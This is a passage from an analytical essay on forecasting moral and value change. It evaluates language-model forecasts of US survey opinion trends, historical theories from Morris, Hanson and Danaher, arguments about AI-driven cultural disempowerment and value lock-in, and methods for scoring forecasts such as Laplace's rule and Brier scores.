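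Ghenis reports that on past data the models beat standard time-series methods, including straight-line extrapolation, by a factor of 2.2. In a 16-question test, a version of GPT-3.5 started from 2010 and predicted the results for 2024. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. It mostly got the direction right but underestimated the size of the changes.

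Such tests may be contaminated, meaning that the model's training data may have included the answers. This model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the 2024 results, but it could have included reports of most of the changes since 2010. A good answer might draw on those reports, and telling the model to use only older data cannot remove their influence. For five of the questions, Ghenis also gives the 2018 figures, which allow a rough check.

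| Opinion | 2010 | 2018 | Predicted for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44% | 50% | 46% | 60% |
| Premarital sex is not wrong at all | 53% | 62% | 56% | 65% |
| Too little spending on racial issues | 34% | 56% | 37% | 51% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 37% | 30% | 40% |
| Favours gun permits | 74% | 72% | 72% | 70% |

Memorization of the 2018 results probably doesn't explain the model's performance on these questions, because a model that had memorized them would hardly have predicted 37 percent on racial spending. But the model's predictions missed by 9.8 points on average, while repeating the 2018 figures would have missed by only 4.6.

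Ghenis ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, months before interviewing for the 2024 survey began. Given figures up to 2021, the model predicted that 69 percent of Americans would say same-sex relations are not wrong at all, with a 90 percent interval of 66 to 72. The actual figure was 54.7 percent, the first reversal in over 30 years. Repeating the 2021 figure of 62 percent would have halved the error, and a straight line fitted to the six figures in the prompt gives about 61 percent. The model also overestimated support for legal marijuana, predicting 73 percent when the actual figure was 68.5.

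Two questions are too few to judge a method, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, the error is informative because the model extended a long trend without allowing for a reversal. Other opinions did not reverse; support for legal abortion for any reason, for example, kept rising. A general forecast of either "liberalization" or "backlash" would therefore have failed on some questions.

### Did opinion really reverse?

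Changes in the survey may explain part of the fall. In 2021 the pandemic forced the GSS to replace most face-to-face interviews with online questionnaires, and Strimling and colleagues report that the response rate dropped from 60 to 17 percent. People who respond may differ from those who don't, and people may answer a sensitive question more frankly online than to an interviewer.

The 2021 figure looks unusual. Between 2018 and 2021, acceptance of same-sex relations rose by 14 points among Democrats but fell slightly among Republicans and independents. If the 2021 sample was unusually liberal, it is better to compare with 2018, when acceptance was 57 percent, which shrinks the fall to about 2 points. However, acceptance was still 61 percent in 2022, and Ghenis lists the 2022 and 2024 surveys as using the same mainly online method, so the switch to online questionnaires can't easily explain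 the fall between those two years.

Ghenis also considers backlash, in which a group's growing rights and visibility lead opponents to organise. Between 2021 and 2024, acceptance fell by 7 points among Republicans, which fits this account, but it also fell by 5 points among Democrats, 2 among independents, and 7 to 10 in every age group. The overall fall of 7 points is larger than the average fall across the three party groups, so the mix of respondents probably changed too. Generational replacement cannot explain the fall, because the youngest adults were still the most accepting.

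Backlash and survey problems may both have contributed to the fall, and a later survey could help separate them. Ghenis leans towards treating the fall as temporary and suggests asking instead what people would value if AI made everyone rich. In 2024, 67 percent of the highest-income quarter of Americans accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43 percent of the lowest. But Ghenis acknowledges that rich and poor people also differ in education and much else, and the comparison of Canada and Hong Kong shows that values can change quite differently despite similar income growth. A forecast that depends on everyone being rich is also hard to score, because nobody can say when it should come true.

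### Adding events to the forecast

If events can break a trend, including them in a model might improve its predictions. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained language models on World Values Survey answers from 28 demographic groups in China and 23 in the United States. To predict a group's answers in 2017 or 2018, the models received the group's answers from the previous survey and a selection of major events from the years between. This improved predictions by up to 31 percent over a basic version of the models, and by up to 34 percent on questions that were not in the training data.

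The result suggests that events carry useful information, but a forecaster in 2012 would not have known the events of 2016. The models' original training data may also have included text about the survey results. Pi and colleagues recorded only each group's most common answer, so a fall in support from 80 to 55 percent would count as no change.

Training models only on old texts is one way to avoid contamination. *Understanding and predicting cultural change* mentions such historical language models among new tools for the field. Researchers could use a model trained on nothing written after 1950 to predict attitudes to divorce in 1980, since its training data could not contain the answer. They could then test forecasts spanning decades without having to wait that long.

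### Why success with events is not enough

AI systems have become very good at a different kind of forecasting. In 2026 they predicted many events on the forecasting platform Metaculus about as well as teams of experts. Ghenis describes an earlier system that looked up relevant information before answering and came close to the accuracy of the human crowd on such platforms. Its calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen, was 0.042, against 0.038 for the crowd. To get that close, it needed extra training and had to combine several forecasts. The economist Steve Bickley describes a 2026 study in *Nature* which found that language models can also predict the results of many social science experiments.

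Skill at answering event questions may help with value forecasts, but it doesn't show how accurate those forecasts are. A typical event question asks whether something will happen by a certain date. As the Forecasting Collaborative point out, answering it doesn't require estimating how much something will change or what path it will take. Recent news often contains strong clues about the next three months but few about the next thirty years. Forecasters who answer short-term questions also learn from hundreds of results a year, whereas someone who predicts what moral opinion will be in 2060 gets one result, too late to improve their method.

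Short tests can also miss the errors that matter most over long periods. Suppose a moral trend has a 2 percent chance of reversing in any given year. A forecaster who ignores reversals will be right about the coming year 98 percent of the time. But the chance that the trend lasts 50 years without reversing is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent.

Forecasters can misjudge how uncertain their forecasts are. In Ghenis's tests over three years, GPT-4o's 80 percent intervals contained the right answer only 59 percent of the time. Ghenis widened the intervals to correct for this and published forecasts up to 2100, including 80 percent acceptance of same-sex relations, with an interval of 69 to 91 percent. The correction is based on errors over three years, and nobody yet knows how much wider the intervals should be for a forecast 76 years ahead.

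## From the historical record to forecasts about AI

Extending a survey trend to 2100 gives a forecast without a theory of how AI affects values. Several writers do have a theory, usually drawn from a much longer stretch of history. Listing their premises separately is useful because the evidence often supports one premise but is barely relevant to the next.

### Energy and values

The archaeologist Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), recalls an old man who rode a donkey through a Greek farming village in 1982 while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris traces both the answer and the students' surprise to the way their societies got energy. His argument runs as follows:

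1. People have had three main ways of capturing energy: foraging, farming and burning fossil fuels.
2. Each way limits which kinds of society can succeed, and societies eventually adopt the values that work best within those limits.
3. The way people capture energy is changing again.
4. Therefore people will abandon many of today's values for a fourth system.

On this account, foragers value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming needs a large workforce with a complex division of labour, so farmers value hierarchy and tolerate less violence. Users of fossil fuels value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence.

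Morris's three systems include only two transitions. Tolerance of violence fell in both, but equality fell in one and rose in the other, so the pattern alone gives no reason to expect more or less equality next time. A forecast has to rely on the mechanism Morris proposes, in which energy sources shape values through the way the workforce is organised. AI is not a source of energy, so the theory applies to it only indirectly, for example if machines replace that workforce.

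Pitetti (2017), in the review *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports the classicist Richard Seaford's objection that classical Athens was a farming society that doesn't fit Morris's type. Pitetti adds that England and Kenya, which Morris places in different ages, belong to one fossil-fuel economy. Morris replies that all scholarship simplifies, and that the only question is how much a problem requires. That is a fair defence of a history covering twenty thousand years, but it is less useful to a forecaster. Athenian democracy lasted nearly two centuries, and an exception that long could last beyond the period covered by most forecasts about AI.

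### Forager values and cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog *Overcoming Bias* that people held farmers' values because farming required them, while foragers' values come more naturally. Wealth and safety therefore let people return to forager values. If AI made everyone richer and safer, people should move further toward forager values.

To test the idea, Hanson asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify them. According to *Staying Like Foragers*, 37 percent of the changes that the models could classify between 1400 and 1726 were towards forager styles, compared with 59 and 65 percent in the next two centuries and 89 percent in the last one. This is weak evidence, since the same models chose and judged the changes. If modern texts mention egalitarian reforms more often than new hierarchies, the models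 would produce a high figure even if the theory were false.

Hanson's other argument is more pessimistic. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* sets out most of its steps:

1. Norms that everybody in a culture shares improve mainly through competition between cultures.
2. Over the last few centuries, the number of distinct cultures has fallen, and famine and war now eliminate fewer of them.
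3. Norms inside the remaining cultures change faster than before.
4. Therefore norms are drifting away from what helps a culture to last, and falling fertility is one result.

Hanson calls this cultural drift. Unlike value drift, it includes changes that campaigners deliberately brought about, as long as those changes were not selected for their effect on a culture's survival.

The premise about competition is the weakest, because people can also compare norms and redesign them, as Smith argued against cultural group selection. *Why Modernist Value Changes?* gives Hanson's best reply, which is that larger cultures provide more trials of things that vary within them, such as business methods, but fewer trials of norms that everyone shares. Having fewer trials does make it harder to learn which norms work. But falling fertility is a single trend with many possible causes, so it can't show that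 norms in general are becoming less adaptive.

*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* estimates that a shrinking population will halt innovation after a little over half a century's worth of further progress, and suggests that human-level AI might arrive before that happens. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* proposes that capitalism could select adaptive AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift, though people could prevent this by shielding AIs from competition or passing laws that tie them to human culture. Such selection would solve the problem as Hanson defines it, but the surviving norms would be those that helped AIs compete, and they might do little for people.

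### Mapping possible values

In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), the philosopher John Danaher proposes a systematic study of how values could change (axiology is the theory of what is good or bad). A society's values can change when people add or drop a value, give moral consideration to more or fewer beings, or rank values differently. Danaher aims at scenario planning and does not try to predict which change will happen. He accepts the philosopher Karl Popper's objections to predicting history, which are that history happens only once and that people react to the predictions they hear.

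His own scenario adapts Morris's theory by replacing energy with intelligence:

1. Societies solve problems through individual, collective and artificial intelligence, in varying proportions.
2. Each kind goes with values that protect and encourage it. Individual intelligence goes with self-reliance and freedom, collective intelligence with solidarity, and artificial intelligence with leisure and abundance.
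3. Therefore a society that relies more on AI will tend to value leisure more and self-reliance less.

This model is closer to the subject than a theory of energy, but its second premise needs evidence that Danaher doesn't supply. He calls it informed speculation and says it is overly simple. The philosopher Hopster objects that the space of possible values is vast, and that the field needs a way to separate realistic possibilities from far-fetched ones. A forecaster would naturally do this by giving each scenario a probability.

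### Culture that no longer depends on people

*Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over their societies step by step, without AI systems ever seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two versions, by Kasirzadeh (2025) and by Kulveit and colleagues (2025). Applied to culture, the argument is:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well because they needed human workers, taxpayers, artists and audiences.
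2. AI will outcompete people in nearly all these roles.
3. Firms and governments that keep people in them will lose ground to those that don't.
4. Therefore institutions and culture may stop serving people, even if nobody intends this.

Unlike Morris, defenders of this argument use history to identify what AI might end. Their case is stronger the less AI resembles earlier technologies. But they still need evidence that dependence on people kept culture useful to people. A historian could look for periods when rulers came to need their subjects less, or employers their workers, and check whether norms then became harsher towards those groups.

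Culture might also serve people because they choose it. A song spreads if people like it, whether a person or an AI composed it. Defenders of the argument can answer that choice requires money and attention, and that displaced workers may have little money. AI agents could also do much of the choosing, and language models already tend to choose text written by other models. This answer is enough to keep the argument plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on who receives the income from AI.

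*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If mass unemployment or political conflict cut off investment in AI, people might keep many of their roles for longer than the argument implies.

### Communities that freeze their values

A different argument predicts that AI could stop values changing in some places:

1. Communities that tried to preserve their values have struggled because outside ideas reached their children, isolation cost them jobs and skills, and older members died.
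2. AI could make isolation cheap by teaching the children, writing the community's novels, screening messages and dealing with outsiders.
3. AI could also make outside media more manipulative, which would give parents a better reason to want isolation.
4. Therefore some communities could preserve today's values for a very long time.

Tomašev and colleagues include a similar effect, which they call a trust trap, in their model of personal assistants. The chance that someone uses an assistant is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of those values, and γ measures how strongly a mismatch discourages use. With γ = 1, the chance is 78 percent when d is 0.5 and 37 percent when d is 1. The formula has no term for circumstances, so people keep using assistants that agree with them even when the shared values no longer suit the world around them.

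One problem for this argument is that a congregation relying on a company's assistant depends on rules the company can rewrite within days. The congregation could avoid this by running its own copy of an openly available model, but it would still have to keep its members from changing their minds or leaving. Many Americans changed their minds about same-sex relations within a decade. The argument is more convincing for a few strict communities than for whole countries.

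### Is AI the same kind of change?

Each forecaster compares AI with the past on a particular feature, and that choice determines which precedents are relevant. Morris would look at energy and Danaher at intelligence, while Farrell and colleagues look at how people use information that others have gathered. The Reformation is relevant if AI is like printing, but if AI is more like a new population of workers who need no wages, the nearest precedents may be slavery or mass migration, though neither is close.

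Defenders of these forecasts can reply that past changes were not alike either. Writing and money are very different, yet both helped people deal with strangers. AI only has to share the feature that changed norms in the past. This is right, but the forecaster has to name that feature beforehand and show that it changed norms, because otherwise almost any episode can serve as a precedent for almost any prediction.

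Danaher usefully suggests checking forecasts by studying places where the technology is already more common. He mentions Japan, where people use robots more widely than in most Western societies, and poor communities that live under more algorithmic surveillance than rich ones. Such comparisons avoid having to infer the effects of software from those of farming. However, Japan differs from other countries in many other ways, so robots may not explain differences in its values.

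### Was technology the cause?

A past association helps a forecaster only if AI changes the cause, not just something that accompanied it. The Seshat regressions found no effect of social complexity on belief in punishing gods, which counts against forecasts based on scale alone. Hanson lists 16 possible causes of value changes in the modern period and polled people on which mattered most. Declining belief in the supernatural ranked first. Relative to its score of 100, confidence in reasoning about values scored 85, and the view that traditional norms no longer helped societies succeed scored 82. Six language models ranked many of the causes quite differently. Neither the polls nor the models' rankings are good evidence of what happened, but the list shows how many alternatives there are to a technological explanation.

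Hanson also separates "pushes", which make people more willing to drop old norms, from "pulls", which favour particular new ones. In the polls, pushes received 2.8 times as much total weight as pulls. If that is roughly right, new norms would be hard to predict even with a correct explanation of why the old ones weakened.

The best defence of forecasting from the historical record is that a forecaster may not need to isolate what caused norms to change. If wealth, trade and technology always arrived together and norms always changed with them, the combination predicts the change. This works when the new case combines the same conditions. Industrialisation raised incomes while drawing people into cities, schools and paid jobs. AI might raise incomes while reducing the need for all three.

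### From centuries to decades

Fully moralizing religion followed a threshold of complexity by about 300 years on average. If a change with that average delay had the same chance of happening every year, the chance of seeing it within 20 years would be only about 6 percent, even if it were certain to happen eventually.

Defenders of shorter timelines can point out that opinions on some moral questions have shifted by more than ten percentage points in a decade, and that AI reaches people faster than a new religion did. People disagree about how much faster society will change. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI systems to take over AI research and then improve rapidly, which could transform society within a few years.

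The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard AI as a "normal technology", argue that people and organisations adapt slowly, and that this will determine the speed of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after an AI system can do something and before society reorganises around it.

For moral norms, Kapoor and Narayanan have the stronger case at present. A norm depends on what people expect of one another, and those expectations don't change just because a model passes a harder test. Enforcement could be an exception, since an employer can start checking every email as soon as the software is good enough. A forecaster might reasonably expect enforcement to change faster than people's views of what is wrong. But if AI soon exceeds human experts at nearly everything, past rates of institutional change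 may be a poor guide.

### Who passes on and enforces norms

In every historical case in the Seshat data, people taught the norms and punished offenders. The models of conformity and punishment assume the same. Forecasts that extrapolate from these findings depend on people keeping both roles, which the disempowerment argument assumes they will lose.

Defenders of continuity reasonably point out that churches and governments have long taught and enforced norms on a scale no village could match, and that people still write the rules for AI systems and decide whether to buy them. But those institutions relied on staff who could refuse to enforce a norm. Jurors sometimes acquit a defendant because they think the law is too harsh, and police officers ignore offences that nobody minds. An automated inspector applies unpopular rules as readily as popular ones unless its designers build in some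 discretion. With automated enforcement, norms that now depend on widespread cooperation might survive without it.

A forecaster can track how far this has gone, for example by measuring the share of penalties that no person reviewed and how often people take a moral question to an assistant instead of a relative or priest. While these numbers are small, models of human learning remain a reasonable starting point.

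### An illustrative calculation

These doubts can go into a probability. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from a real dataset. Suppose that 19 of 19 regions changed in one direction after their societies grew. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will go the same way as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is the number of past cases that went that way and n is the total. It assumes that the cases are independent, and that before seeing any of them the forecaster thought every underlying rate equally likely. For 19 out of 19, the result is 20/21, or about 0.95.

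If neighbouring regions copied each other or belonged to the same empires, perhaps only four cases were independent. The rule then gives 5/6, or about 0.83. Suppose also that the forecaster sees a 0.3 chance that the past pattern applies to AI, and considers either direction equally likely if it doesn't:

0.3 × 0.83 + 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60

Most of the fall comes from doubt about whether the past applies to AI. If all 19 cases were independent, the answer would still be only 0.64, and no number of additional cases would raise it above 0.65. To reach 0.80 with four independent cases, the forecaster would have to be 90 percent sure that the pattern applies. Evidence about how AI resembles earlier causes is therefore much more useful here than data on additional ancient regions.

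The calculation covers only the direction of change, which has two possible outcomes. A forecast that a particular new norm will emerge by a particular date should usually have a lower probability.

### Forecasts that can be scored

The forecast "AI will make people more tolerant" is nearly impossible to prove wrong. A forecast that can be scored specifies the population, the part of the moral code, the measure, the date and the rival causes. The table gives two examples with illustrative probabilities, one based on Danaher's scenario and one on the argument about frozen values.

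| | Work and leisure | Moral change among AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in countries covered by both the 2017–2022 World Values Survey and the first wave completed after 2030 | 4,000 American adults interviewed in 2027 and again in 2032 |
| Part of the moral code | Ranking of values | Content |
| Measure | Share who call work "very important" in their lives | Share who change sides on at least one of five moral questions, such as whether premarital sex is wrong |
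| Forecast | The share falls at least 3 points further in the half of countries where AI use at work grew most | The share is at least 5 points lower among daily users of a personal assistant than among similar non-users |
| Date | When the new wave appears; void if none appears by the end of 2035 | End of 2032 |
| Rival causes to control for | Ageing, income, unemployment, earlier trends | Age, education, religion, strength of opinion in 2027 |
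| Probability | 60% | 55% |

Two theories imply different results for the forecast about AI users. Users should change sides less often than others if assistants hold people to their past values, but could change sides more often if assistants persuade people, as in the Hong Kong experiment. But people with settled opinions may also be more likely to choose an assistant that agrees with them. Researchers could deal with this by offering free subscriptions to a random half of the sample and comparing everyone who was offered one with everyone who wasn't.

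The forecast about work has no such random assignment, so if it came true, it would support Danaher's scenario without proving that AI caused the shift. The forecaster should also publish a baseline that simply extends past trends, because a forecast that is no more accurate than this baseline doesn't support a theory about AI.

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and PolicyEngine's *Related Work* notes that 0.25 represents random guessing. A forecast of 0.60 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If events with that forecast happen 60 percent of the time, the average score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. Forecasters would need nearly 400 independent questions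 for that difference to be two standard errors above zero. To test a theory of value change, they therefore need many questions about different norms and countries, and they must account for single events, such as a war or a change to a popular AI assistant, that could affect many answers at once.
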